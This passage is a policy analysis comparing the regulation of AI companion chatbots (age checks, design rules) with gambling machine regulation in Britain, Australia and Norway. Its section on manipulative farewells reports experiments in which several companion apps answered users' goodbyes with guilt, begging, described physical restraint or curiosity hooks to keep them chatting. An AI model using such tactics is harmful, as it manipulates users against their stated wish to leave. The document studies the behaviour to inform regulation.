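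The signal cannot establish the age of someone who uses a web browser. For these users, operators must follow the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The attorney general's proposed regulations under that law would let operators estimate age from a user's face, check government identification, or use cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. Operators could not rely on a user's own statement of age.

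The app route is weaker than the website route. The operating system does not have to verify the age that someone types in, so the app route also depends on a declaration, made when the phone is set up. This works well if a parent sets up a child's phone. But if a 14-year-old sets up her own phone as an adult, every companion app she downloads will treat her as an adult, even though the same companion's website would have to check her age properly.

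An operator can avoid checking ages by giving every user the protections meant for children. Under the text of the law published by GovBuddy, those default settings must then stay in place until the operator actually knows that a user is not a child. A widower who talks to his companion for three hours every evening would be cut off after two unless he proved his age.

The daily limit covers all of one operator's companion chatbots combined, so a child with apps from two companies could use them for four hours a day. The law also doesn't define a session, so an operator could perhaps treat a five-minute break as the end of one. The one-hour session limit would then do little more than a break reminder.

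New York's law requires operators to check users' ages only if they offer certain features, such as a chatbot that claims to have human emotions. Those operators must offer more than one method of checking, including at least one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. The New York State Senate's text lets operators rely on a user's own statement only if the user claims to be a minor. It doesn't let parents switch the features on, whereas California's law lets parents change its default settings.

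In China, companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, and children under 14 need a guardian's explicit consent for any other human-like companion, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Providers must take measures to identify minors, and their service agreements must require users to give their age and a guardian or emergency contact. An earlier Chinese regulation imposes identity checks on some AI services, according to Latham & Watkins. Lying about age is probably harder there than in California, but many children got past the gaming limits by using a parent's identity, and they could do the same with AI companions.

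### Errors in estimating age

Facial age estimators admit some minors and block some adults. An operator can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, unless it uses a more accurate estimator.

Suppose an app has 100,000 users: 10,000 are 14 years old, 10,000 are 17, 20,000 are 19, 20,000 are 25 and 40,000 are 35. Its age estimator is right on average, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of three years, so a typical estimate is off by about 2.4 years. The app admits anyone whose estimated age is at or above a threshold. If the threshold is 21, a 17-year-old gets in when the estimate is at least four years too high. That is 1.33 standard deviations, which happens 9 percent of the time.

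| Threshold | Minors admitted, out of 20,000 | Adults blocked, out of 80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4,600 (23%) | 7,600 (9%) |
| 21 | 1,000 (5%) | 16,800 (21%) |
| 25 | 40 (0.2%) | 29,600 (37%) |

The mistakes mostly affect people close to the limit. With a threshold of 18, about 3,700 of the 4,600 minors who get in are 17. A threshold of 21 locks out three-quarters of the 19-year-olds but almost none of the 35-year-olds.

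The accuracy assumed here is plausible. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six age estimators on visa photographs and found an average error of 3.1 years, down from 4.3 a decade earlier. That average covers adults of all ages as well as teenagers. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's, so an operator that used one threshold for everybody would make more mistakes about women.

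Retries can undo a strict threshold. If errors were independent, a 17-year-old with a 9 percent chance of passing each attempt would have a 25 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The real figure would be lower because the errors are partly due to the person's face, but better lighting or some make-up might help the teenager pass.

Adults who fail the estimate can usually show identification instead. If a fifth of the 16,800 adults blocked at a threshold of 21 had no identification or refused to show it, about 3,400 would stay blocked. A complete bar would deny them the product, but in New York they could still use the chatbot without the listed features. Restricted versions therefore make it easier to justify a strict threshold.

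### Privacy and the choice between defaults and parents

Age checks can create new collections of sensitive data. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers had gained access to a supplier's systems and might have seen the identity documents of about 70,000 users. Many of those users had submitted the documents to appeal a decision about their age. The risk is greater for AI companions, because an identity document can link a user's name to conversations the user thought were anonymous.

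New York's law partly addresses this objection by requiring operators to delete the information immediately and use it for nothing else. California's signal gives the app an age bracket instead of a birth date. These rules reduce the risk, but a user cannot easily confirm that a company has deleted a photograph of her passport. Immediate deletion also makes it harder for a regulator to check later whether the company's decisions were correct.

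The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies, opposes age checks for all users, complete bans for minors and time limits set by law. Its paper *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) proposes an optional "child flag" instead. A parent would turn it on once for each device, and apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for it and block the child. Adults would not have to do anything, and chatbots would collect no extra data.

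This would be less intrusive than anything in the three laws, but it protects only the children whose parents switch it on, and perhaps few parents would. In January 2024 the chief executive of Snap told the US Senate that about 400,000, or 2 percent, of Snapchat's roughly 20 million American teenage users had linked their accounts to a parent's. The children whose parents never look at the settings may also be those who most need protection. California deals with this by making the restrictions the default and leaving them in place if no parent has linked an account.

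Defaults also have critics. The CHATBOT Act, a federal bill that Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and switch off notifications. Ambrose considers the bill flawed but approves of the role it gives parents. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), calls it a one-size-fits-all mandate. They disagree partly about whether controls prescribed by law give parents a choice or make the choice for them. California's version looks fairly easy to defend on this point, since parents who disagree with a default can change it.

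Teenagers have an interest in privacy from their parents too. China requires providers to let parents see summaries of a minor's use, which could deter a teenager from asking about abuse at home. California's law has more safeguards. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it may notify a linked parent only if this does not risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child it is doing so. Otherwise it must give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

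### Free speech

In the United States, age limits on chatbots may also conflict with the First Amendment. The Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), holding that games are protected speech and that the state had not shown a direct link to harm. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. The majority reasoned that the state may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, and that the burden on adults was incidental.

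Most conversations with companions are not obscene, so a complete bar would look more like the law that failed in 2011. A bar on particular features is more likely to survive if a court treats those features as product design, but New York's list includes expressing personal opinions, which sounds like speech. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it is. Even if a chatbot has no right to speak, its adult users may have a right to receive its output without first identifying themselves.

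The evidence legislators can offer matters because in 2011 the Court dismissed studies of violent games for showing only correlation, not cause. Kirk and colleagues' randomised trial is better evidence, but it enrolled only adults.

### Evasion and the case for a restricted version

Minors will evade some of these rules. Zendle and colleagues argue that online age rules work only if nearly all companies comply and young people cannot easily get around the checks. They cite minors who bought e-cigarettes online with false identification and adolescents who reached pornography through a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location. A teenager in New York could use a VPN to appear to be in another state, although the law would still apply to her.

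An age limit can do some good without stopping everybody, as the drinking age does, but those who evade it may end up worse off. Teenagers whom the large apps turn away can probably find a small one with no age check and few safeguards. They would have less reason to look for one if they could still use a plainer version of a large app, which is the best argument for restricting the product instead of barring minors from it.

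California's law may still lead more companies to exclude minors. An operator that does so must check ages and publish how it checks them, but it avoids the risk assessments, audits, parental controls and time limits. Excluding minors is the obvious choice for a company with few young users and little money. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025, before any of these duties existed. If most careful companies do the same, the restricted versions that the legislature designed will have few users, and teenagers who still want a companion will have to choose among the companies that were least careful about checking ages.

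## Design rules: slot machines and companion features

A restricted version of a companion protects minors only if it leaves out the harmful features. Gambling regulators have long tried to find and limit the harmful features of slot machines. They have an advantage because much of the harm depends on numbers that a rule can set exactly, such as the stake and the time between games.

### How a slot machine holds a player

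The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years interviewing gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design* (2012). Many of the heaviest players told her they no longer played to win, but to stay in what they called the zone, where time, money and other people faded away. Some resented a jackpot because it interrupted them. Many of her interviewees already had gambling problems, so the book can't show how common this is, but it explains why someone would keep playing without expecting to win.

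Speed helps keep players in the zone because it leaves little time to reconsider. Designers replaced the lever with a button and coins with stored credit, and practised video-poker players can play 900 or more hands an hour. Play is also continuous, with no natural place to stop until the money runs out.

Slot machine wins come at random. In the 1950s the psychologist B. F. Skinner and his colleagues showed that pigeons rewarded after an unpredictable number of pecks keep pecking fast, and continue long after the rewards stop.

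A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two jackpot symbols on the line and a third just above it. Makers can program the machine's chip to produce near misses more often than the visible reels would suggest. Clark and colleagues (2009) found that near misses felt worse than ordinary losses but made people want to play more, at least when they had chosen the symbol themselves. It is less clear whether people then play for longer. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2020) reviewed decades of experiments and found little evidence that they do.

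Modern machines also present some losses as wins. Someone who bets 1p on each of 100 lines and gets 30p back has lost 70p, but the machine plays its winning music. Dixon and colleagues (2010) found that new players sweated about as much after these losses as after real wins.

### Expected loss per hour

If a player stakes *s* on each game and plays *g* games an hour, and the machine keeps a share *h* of the money staked, the expected loss per hour is

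*L* = *s* × *g* × *h*.

A regulator can reduce the loss by limiting any of the three. In 2019 Britain limited the stake on fixed-odds betting terminals, the machines in betting shops that offer roulette on a screen.

The maximum stake on these terminals had been £100 every 20 seconds, which allowed 180 games an hour, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Betting machine stakes cut to £2*. The trade blog BTC puts the return to roulette players at 97.3 percent, which leaves the house 2.7 percent, the usual figure for a 37-number wheel with one zero. At full stake and full speed, the expected loss was £100 × 180 × 0.027, or £486 an hour. A £2 maximum reduces that to £9.72 at the same speed.

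Actual losses vary widely around the expected loss. If someone bets £100 on red 180 times in an hour, the standard deviation is about £1,340, so roughly one such hour in six would end with a loss of more than £1,800. With £2 bets, roughly one hour in six would end with a loss of more than about £37.

Few people played like that. UK Parliament's *Fixed odds betting terminals* gives a median session of just under four minutes and a median loss of £5, although players lost more than £60 in a tenth of sessions. The stake limit targeted a minority of sessions.

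The table applies the formula to several British rules. The 5 percent house share for online slots is an assumption.

| Game | Maximum stake | Games per hour | House share | Expected loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting-shop roulette before April 2019 | £100 | 180 | 2.7% | £486 |
| The same, with the limit the regulator had recommended | £30 | 180 | 2.7% | £146 |
| The same since April 2019 | £2 | 180 | 2.7% | £9.72 |
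| Slot game in a betting shop | £2 | 1,440 | 10% | £288 |
| Online slot since 2025, aged 25 and over | £5 | 1,440 | 5% | £360 |
| Online slot since 2025, aged 18 to 24 | £2 | 1,440 | 5% | £144 |

A £2 slot game can cost far more per hour than £2 roulette, because it is eight times as fast and keeps a larger share of each bet. A roulette player would have to stake about £59 a spin to lose money at the same rate. The regulator recommended stake limits of £30 for games such as roulette and £2 for slot games, according to SBC News' *Gambling Commission recommends £30/£2 FOBT stake limits to Government* (2018). Measured by the rate of loss, the £30 limit was already stricter than the £2 limit, but the government chose £2 for both.

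### What the 2019 stake cut achieved

Players' losses on the high-stake games fell sharply after the stake cut. The Christian Institute's *Money lost to addictive FOBTs drops dramatically*, a campaign group's summary of official figures, gives losses of more than £1.1 billion in the year before the cut and £624 million in the year to September 2019. The first six months of that second year came before the cut. If players lost money at the old rate in those months, they lost only about £75 million in the next six, a fall of nearly 90 percent. The University of Birmingham's *Harmful impacts of gambling* gives a fall of 45 percent, which may come from the same overlapping periods.

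But the same terminals also offered £2 slot games, and a roulette player could switch to one without leaving the seat, so total losses on betting-shop machines are a better test. The University of Birmingham puts them at £1.82 billion in 2016. In the first three months of 2026, players lost £276 million on machines in the largest operators' shops, according to the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026). At that rate, they would lose about £1.1 billion a year, roughly 40 percent less than in 2016 before allowing for inflation. The comparison is crude because the 2026 figure leaves out small operators and many shops have closed, but it suggests that losses fell by much less than the 98 percent cut in the maximum stake.

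There is less evidence about harm. GGB News' *Reduced Stakes Reduced Calls to Police from Bookies* reports that betting shops' calls to the police fell by 38 percent in a year, from 2,907 to 1,803. According to the article, the new limit applied for only three months of the second year. If so, even preventing every call in those months would have cut the total by only about a quarter, so something else must have contributed. The Gambling Commission also thought that other factors contributed.

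Opponents had predicted that thousands of betting shops would close and that problem gamblers would move to other machines or go online, according to Velvet Glove, Iron Fist's *FOBTs* (2022), a critic's blog post. The pandemic closed the shops less than a year after the cut, so comparing the years before and after can't separate the pandemic's effects from those of the new limit.

### Speed and stake limits for online slots

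In October 2021, when Britain's online slots had no legal stake limit, the Gambling Commission changed their design. Lewis Silkin's *A prime slot* (2023), a law firm's summary, lists four things the Commission banned: spins shorter than 2.5 seconds, automatic play, features that speed up the game or give an illusion of control, and sounds or images that celebrate a win when the player gets back no more than the stake. Three of these closely match mechanisms described above.

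The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* compares the six months before the rules with the six months after. The share of sessions longer than an hour fell from 7.8 to 6.9 percent, and the share of accounts that lost more than £1,000 in a month fell from 1.9 to 1.7 percent. Players did not make up for slower games by raising their stakes. The number of bets over £100 fell by more than half, to about 175,000, though some companies may have voluntarily set lower maximum bets.

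But the number of sessions rose from 32.6 million to 39.2 million a month, so there were about 6 percent more long sessions than before, even though they made up a smaller share. Total spins also rose, from 35.6 billion to 36.5 billion. Dividing spins by sessions gives about 182 spins per session before the rules and 155 after. The industry's revenue from slots kept growing.

The Gambling Commission concluded that play had become less intense, with little movement to other products, and found no sign that leisure gamblers enjoyed the games less. But players were no better at stopping when they had intended to, which matters more for a compulsive product, and the regulator could not tell whether problem gambling had fallen. It had no comparison group and compared a spring and summer with an autumn and winter. Vixio's *UK Slot Design Limits Questionable, Says Panel* (2022) reports that some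 people in the industry thought the rules had done little to limit harm and might have made the games more fun.

Experiments also give more support to stake limits than to speed limits. *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling*, a review, describes an Australian trial of modified machines. Slower play made no significant difference to time spent, number of bets or money lost, but players on machines with a $1 maximum bet played for less time, made fewer bets and lost less. In another study, with more than 400 people in Sydney hotels and clubs, slowing the games from three seconds to five did not change players' intention to keep playing. The first trial had too few problem gamblers to show whether they respond differently, and people may gamble more carefully when researchers are watching.

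Britain then extended the design rules to other online games, requiring each game to last at least five seconds, as Wiggin's *Key guidance/information from the Gambling Commission* sets out. It also capped stakes on online slots. The government consulted on limits between £2 and £15, according to DCMS's *Government response to consultation*, and chose £5 from April 2025, with a £2 limit for adults under 25 from May.

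Players lost more on online slots after the caps took effect, according to early figures from the Gambling Commission. Losses in January to March 2026 were £773 million, 12 percent higher than in the same months of 2025, before the caps. The number of spins rose by 7 percent and the number of active accounts by 6 percent, so players lost about 5 percent more per spin and per account. The loss per session fell from £4.01 to £3.82, but some operators had changed how they measure sessions.

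This doesn't show that the caps failed. Losses might have risen faster without them, and the heaviest players may be losing less while everyone else loses more. The caps also directly affect few bets, since only 3.3 percent of spins were above £2 even in 2021–22. The Gambling Commission expects the first findings from a formal evaluation by the end of 2026, which should give a better answer.

### Designing around the rules

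Companies tested the 2019 limit almost immediately. In the first days of April, Paddy Power and Betfred introduced games that resembled roulette but took much larger bets, on the theory that they were not machine games. Both companies withdrew the games after the Gambling Commission objected.

Suppliers had used similar methods before. When Parliament passed the Gambling Act in 2005, the terminals offered high-stake roulette and low-stake slot games, but no high-stake slots. According to the Campaign for Fairer Gambling, in PoliticsHome's *Gamblers winning on bookies high stakes slots according to Gambling Commission data*, suppliers built hybrid games that began with ordinary £2 slot play and then switched to the higher stakes allowed for roulette. Because the Act had set limits by category of game, a hybrid could use whichever category was more profitable.

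Players adapt to rules too. From 2015, anyone who wanted to stake more than £50 at a time had to register an account or ask staff for permission. *FOB-Ts in British betting shops* (Forrest and McHale, 2017) studied the effects of this rule. A government evaluation in 2016 found that players had moved much of the money they used to stake in bets above £50 to bets just below that amount. By the formula, a player who stakes £50 at full speed still loses £243 an hour.

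The 2021 rules have been harder to get round. The Gambling Commission reports no new games designed to breach them, probably because the rules require at least 2.5 seconds between spins on every online slot, whatever the maker calls it.

### Voluntary and compulsory pre-commitment

A stake limit has to suit everybody, whereas voluntary pre-commitment lets players choose their own limits. Victoria, in Australia, has had such a system, called YourPlay, on its gaming machines since December 2015. Players can register for a card, set limits on time or money and get a warning when they reach them. Almost nobody uses it. The South Australian Centre for Economic Studies evaluated YourPlay for the state government in 2019 and found that far less than 1 percent of the money bet in pubs and clubs went through it.

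Persuading more people to set limits may not help much. In a randomised trial on a gambling website (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019), new customers who were prompted to set a deposit limit were much more likely to set one, but they lost about as much money as those who weren't prompted. Customers could choose a limit too high to restrict their spending.

A compulsory limit can have the same defect. *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) studied 47,000 customers of the bookmaker bwin, which imposed deposit limits on all of them. Only 0.3 percent exceeded the limits over two years, and their gambling was slightly worse afterwards.

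Norway set much tighter limits. The government removed the old machines, and in 2009 the state-owned gambling company introduced new ones. Players had to use a personal card and could lose at most 400 kroner a day and 2,200 a month. There was only one legal operator, so a player who reached the limit could not continue on a rival's machine.

It is hard to say how much of Norway's improvement came from these limits. *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* finds that gambling fell most steeply between 2005 and 2007, before the new machines arrived, and that slot play later rose somewhat. Participation also fell in Sweden and Denmark over a similar period. The limits may have made the new machines less harmful than the old ones, but a survey of how many people gamble can't show that.

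Finland's experience is also encouraging but unclear. *Availability restrictions and mandatory precommitment in land-based gambling* links lower monthly loss limits for fast online games to a 10-point fall in an index of total gambling revenue (early 2019 = 100). The index covers both online and offline gambling, so the fall was not just a shift from one to the other. But the pandemic was disrupting gambling at the time, and the figures would not include offshore sites.

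Tasmania announced in 2022 that it would require a card with a default loss limit of A$100 a day, then shelved the plan in 2024. So Australia still has no good comparison between a voluntary and a compulsory system covering a whole state. The evidence shows that voluntary limits reach few people, but it is less clear how much a compulsory limit would achieve.

### Companion features that might play the same part

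The loss formula has no direct counterpart for companions, but daily time spent can be calculated in a similar way, by multiplying the number of sessions by their average length. Unprompted messages from the companion can add sessions, and a character that discourages the user from leaving can make them longer.

A conversation with a companion is continuous, like slot play, because every reply invites another message. It also involves chance, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Character.AI lets users swipe for a different version of a reply, so someone hoping for a better one can keep swiping. Nobody seems to have shown that these similarities make people use companions more than they want to.

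AI companions' memory, flattery and claimed feelings have no counterpart in slot machines. These features probably work through attachment, whereas slot machines work without it. The evidence for them is uneven. The trial by Kirk and colleagues found that a warm manner affected users but memory had little effect. However, it lasted only a month, and memory may matter more after a year, when leaving would mean losing a long shared history.

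Bernstein, in *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media*, argues for restricting notifications, excessive praise and expressions of emotional attachment, such as a chatbot's promise that it will always be there. She compares notifications to social media features that some states already restrict. The comparison is reasonable, but researchers have not published a trial of companion notifications. Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026), in *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, used a randomised field experiment to study what happens when people with betting accounts opt out of emails, texts and push notifications. A companion firm could run the same kind of experiment by switching off notifications for a random group of users.

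### Experiments on manipulative farewells

Discouraging users from ending a chat is the companion feature with the most direct experimental evidence. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 23 percent of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 percent of those in two other collections. In the longest conversations, the share could exceed half.

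They then tested six popular apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers classified the replies. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye or described holding the user back. The share of manipulative replies was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.AI and 13.5 percent for Chai, or 37 percent across the five. The sixth app, the well-being app Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

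The audit can't show that the firms intended this. On three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters at random, many of them written by users. A language model may also have learned from fiction to press users to stay when they say goodbye, but Flourish shows that a firm can avoid this.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered in one of six ways, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

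| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
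| Claims to exist only for the user and begs | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. The team read 250 of the continued conversations, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, including one who offered to reconnect after eight that evening after the companion had described holding them back.

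In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so this kind of manipulation evidently doesn't require a long relationship. The hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but did not raise enjoyment.

These effects are large in relative terms but add little time. The hint kept people for about 82 extra seconds. If users said goodbye in 23 percent of conversations, and 37 percent of those farewells got an equally effective reply, the average conversation would be only seven seconds longer. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may not have strongly wanted to leave. A student trying to get to sleep might be firmer about leaving, or might be easier to draw back in.

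The better argument for a rule is that these replies work against people when they try to stop, and someone who struggles to leave may be drawn back several times in a night.

Competition probably won't solve the problem either. De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 people to judge the same replies. The begging and arm-grabbing made people more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it. The hint, which was the most effective at keeping people, had neither effect, so a firm that listened to its customers would drop the begging and arm-grabbing but keep the hint.

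### The design provisions in New York, California and China

New York's 2026 law forbids 12 features for minors and for users whose age the operator has not checked. Eight concern the imitation of a person. Under the New York State Senate's text, a chatbot may not

- suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions
- claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
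- present personal opinions or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user
- ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago
- deceive minors about its mechanical nature
- simulate companionship in any other way that the attorney general forbids by regulation.

The other four are promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help; putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails; and sexually explicit content.

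California relies on default settings for features controlled by an app's ordinary code, and on a duty to take "reasonable measures" for what the chatbot writes. China's measures protect adults as well.

| Feature | New York, from January 2027 | California, from July 2027 | China, since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | No use of older health or personal information | Off unless a parent switches it on | Allowed, but users can delete their data |
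| Unprompted messages | No unprompted questions about emotions | Push notifications off unless a parent switches them on | No specific rule |
| Flattery | Forbidden | Reasonable measures against excessive praise | No "excessively catering to users" |
| Claimed feelings | Forbidden | Reasonable measures to prevent them | No specific rule, but users must know they are talking to AI |
| Resistance to a goodbye | Forbidden if it is an emotional appeal | Reasonable measures against discouraging breaks | The service must stop promptly |

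Only China clearly forbids the most effective reply in the farewell experiment, in which the companion mentions having one more thing to say. In New York, a companion that begs a teenager to stay is making an emotional appeal, but this reply arguably isn't one. California's wording about discouraging breaks might cover it. China's exit rule, as Latham & Watkins describe it, requires providers to offer an easy way out, such as a button or a spoken command, and forbids them to obstruct an exit by continuing the interaction, whether the reply is needy, angry or charming. Users who are happy with their companions lose almost nothing under this rule.

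New York's memory rule could do some harm. Suppose a 15-year-old mentions self-harm on Monday and opens a new chat on Tuesday. The law's wording bars the chatbot from using what she wrote the day before, because it concerns her health. California's definition of memory excludes information needed for a child's safety, according to the text published by GovBuddy, so an operator there could still use it. California also lets apps store the chats of 16- and 17-year-olds so they can continue them later, as long as the operator doesn't build a lasting profile from the chats. Both states have made memory a main target, although the evidence that it does harm is weak.

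California also requires reasonable measures to keep chatbots from suggesting that a child needs to return often, asking for gifts or purchases to keep up the relationship, or claiming a special understanding of the child. These resemble gambling or sales tactics. The ban on asking for purchases looks well suited to firms that sell credits by the message.

China's broadest provisions forbid companies to induce emotional dependence or addiction, or to design a service to replace real social contact. These come closest to describing the harm, but a designer can't easily tell what they rule out. Quartz (2026) reported that ByteDance planned to remove the tool for customising personas from Doubao, China's most widely used chatbot, when the rules took effect, and that Alibaba had announced a similar change to Qwen. The companies may have found the rules too vague to risk breaking, or may have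 wanted their assistants to fall outside the definition of a companion. Either way, users lost the whole feature, including any harmless uses of it.

### What an outsider can test

A regulator can check a stake limit by trying to bet more. Some of the companion rules are almost as easy to check. An inspector with a test account can see whether notifications arrive by default, whether the app cuts a child off after two hours and whether there is an exit button. To test memory, the inspector can mention a sick grandmother, wait 13 hours, start a new chat and look for any reference to her. An app could still use the information without mentioning it, for instance by taking a gentler tone, so a complete check would need access to the company's records.

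The farewell audit shows that outsiders can also test a conversational rule. It required no help from the companies, and the two people classifying the replies agreed almost every time. With 200 farewells per app, the margin of error for a rate of 13.5 percent is about 5 percentage points either way, small enough to distinguish Chai from PolyBuzz.

Flattery is harder to judge. A tutor who tells a struggling pupil that her essay is much better than the last one may be flattering her or telling the truth, and an inspector would have to read the essays to know. Claimed feelings are easier to spot, but they appear even in routine phrases. "I'm happy to help" suggests an emotion, and a literal reading of New York's law would forbid it. Regulators could reduce disputes by publishing examples of what would and wouldn't count.

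To test whether an AI companion makes users dependent, an inspector would have to follow them for weeks, as in a safety trial, because no single message would show it.

### Limiting a learned behaviour

A slot machine with a £2 limit never accepts £2.01, because its code rejects the bet. Notifications, stored memory, timers and exit buttons also depend on ordinary code, so a firm can switch them off just as reliably. But the model learned the companion's manner from examples, and instructions or further training make unwanted replies rarer without ruling them out.

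Even a low rate produces frequent failures. If a share *p* of replies break a rule, the chance of at least one failure in *n* replies is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose one reply in 1,000 is flattering, and a teenager gets 100 replies a day. Over 30 days, she has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one flattering reply. A second model could check each reply before she sees it. If it caught nine in ten of the flattering ones, her chance would fall to 26 percent, but an app with 100,000 such users would still send about 30,000 flattering replies a month. The checker would also block some harmless replies, and a stricter one would block more.

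New York's law covers a feature that appears "at any point" in an interaction, so on a strict reading a single lapse violates it. California's standard of reasonable measures allows for occasional failures, but an operator can't know in advance how many are acceptable. A legislature could instead set a maximum failure rate and a test for it. If the limit were one manipulative reply per 100 farewells, an inspector who tried 300 farewells and got no manipulative replies could be about 95 percent confident that the app complied.

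Setting a maximum for warmth would be harder, even though engineers can adjust it, as Kirk's team did. Warmth settings have no common unit, so the same setting might make one model polite and another affectionate. The effects also don't rise steadily with warmth. Halving the maximum stake halves the most a player can expect to lose in an hour, but in Kirk's trial moderately warm models had stronger effects than the warmest ones. Halving maximum warmth could therefore move companions from a less harmful setting to the most harmful one.

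## Bans

A government that can't reliably limit a product's harmful features can ban the product. A ban's effect depends on whether sellers obey it, where users go next and what happens to people who are already dependent on the product. On all three points, Norway's removal of slot machines went better than Belgium's ban on loot boxes or the American ban on supplying opiates to addicted people.

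### Norway's slot machines

In 2001 more than 100 private operators ran about 19,000 slot machines in Norway, in places such as shopping centres, grocery shops and bus stations. *Gambling and gambling regulation in Norway* (Rossow, 2014) describes them as the most common game among problem gamblers, both adults and teenagers. The government decided to give the state-owned gambling company a monopoly on machines. The private operators challenged the decision up to the Supreme Court and lost.

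From July 1, 2006, Norway's slot machines could no longer take banknotes, so players had to use coins. A year later, operators had to remove the machines. Until the state company introduced its own in 2009, Norwegians could find similar games only in bingo halls or online. There were about a fifth as many of the new machines, and they had compulsory loss limits.

The operators obeyed, and few players seem to have moved to other games. *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*, which draws on telephone surveys of about 2,000 Norwegians a year, estimates that 18.7 percent of people played slot machines in 2005–2007, but only 1.5 percent played them or their replacements in 2008–2013. Participation rose from 1.7 to 2.3 percent in bingo halls, from 3.6 to 4.2 percent on foreign websites, and from 0.7 to 1.6 percent in online casino-style games. These increases total 2.1 percentage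 points, compared with a fall of 17.2 points for slot machines. Even that total counts some people twice, because foreign websites offered most of the online games. However, the surveys had low response rates, and only about one in ten people took part in June 2010.

*Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (Lund, 2009) surveyed 1,293 slot players twice in 2007 and found no displacement to other gambling. After the machines were removed, these players gambled less often, had fewer gambling problems and cut back on other games too. Even the most active players gambled less, and there was no sign of illegal machines. But the second survey took place within six months of the removal, so players had little time to find substitutes.

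Calls to the national helpline for problem gamblers fell 69 percent, from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008, while revenue from all gambling fell 33 percent. Rossow suggests that people may have lost interest in the helpline, but that makes it hard to explain why calls rose again, though not to their old level, after the state machines arrived. The banknote rule explains part of the fall, because turnover and calls had already dropped after it took effect, before the ban.

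Surveys of problem gambling are less clear. The share of adults with at least a moderate problem was 5.5 percent in 2005, 4.3 percent in 2007, 3.6 percent in 2008 and 4.4 percent in 2010, after the new machines arrived. *Changes in Norwegian Gambling Habits*, by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reports no significant change between its surveys before and after the removal. The fall from 4.3 to 3.6 percent could easily be due to chance, since it is a difference of 14 people in a sample of 2,000. School surveys by Rossow and Hansen found less problem gambling among teenagers after the banknote rule, but mixed results after the removal.

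The removal helped some heavy players much more than others. In SINTEF's telephone interviews with 48 gamblers, about half of the slot players had greatly reduced their gambling or stopped, while the other half gambled as much as before or more. These shares are rough because the sample was so small. *After the Ban of Slot Machines in Norway* (2013) compared 99 patients who entered a Bergen clinic before or after the removal. The later patients mostly gambled online or bet on sports, and they had more debt and more suicidal thoughts and attempts. This could be true even if the ban made no one worse, because if many slot players recovered without treatment, the clinic would have been left with people who had other, more severe problems.

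Some slot machine players may also have moved later to gambling on mobile phones, which barely existed in 2007. Problem gambling rose between 2015 and 2019, and the University of Bergen lists easier access to online gambling and more play on mobile phones among the possible causes. If a country removed its slot machines today, players could already gamble on their phones instead.

### Loot boxes in Belgium

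Belgium's gambling regulator declared paid loot boxes illegal in 2018 because the country's definition of gambling doesn't require a prize worth money. Four years later, Xiao checked whether the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium still contained them. He chose these games because players are most likely to come across them and a regulator should check them first. The top 100 mobile games accounted for 53.5 percent of players' spending worldwide in 2020.

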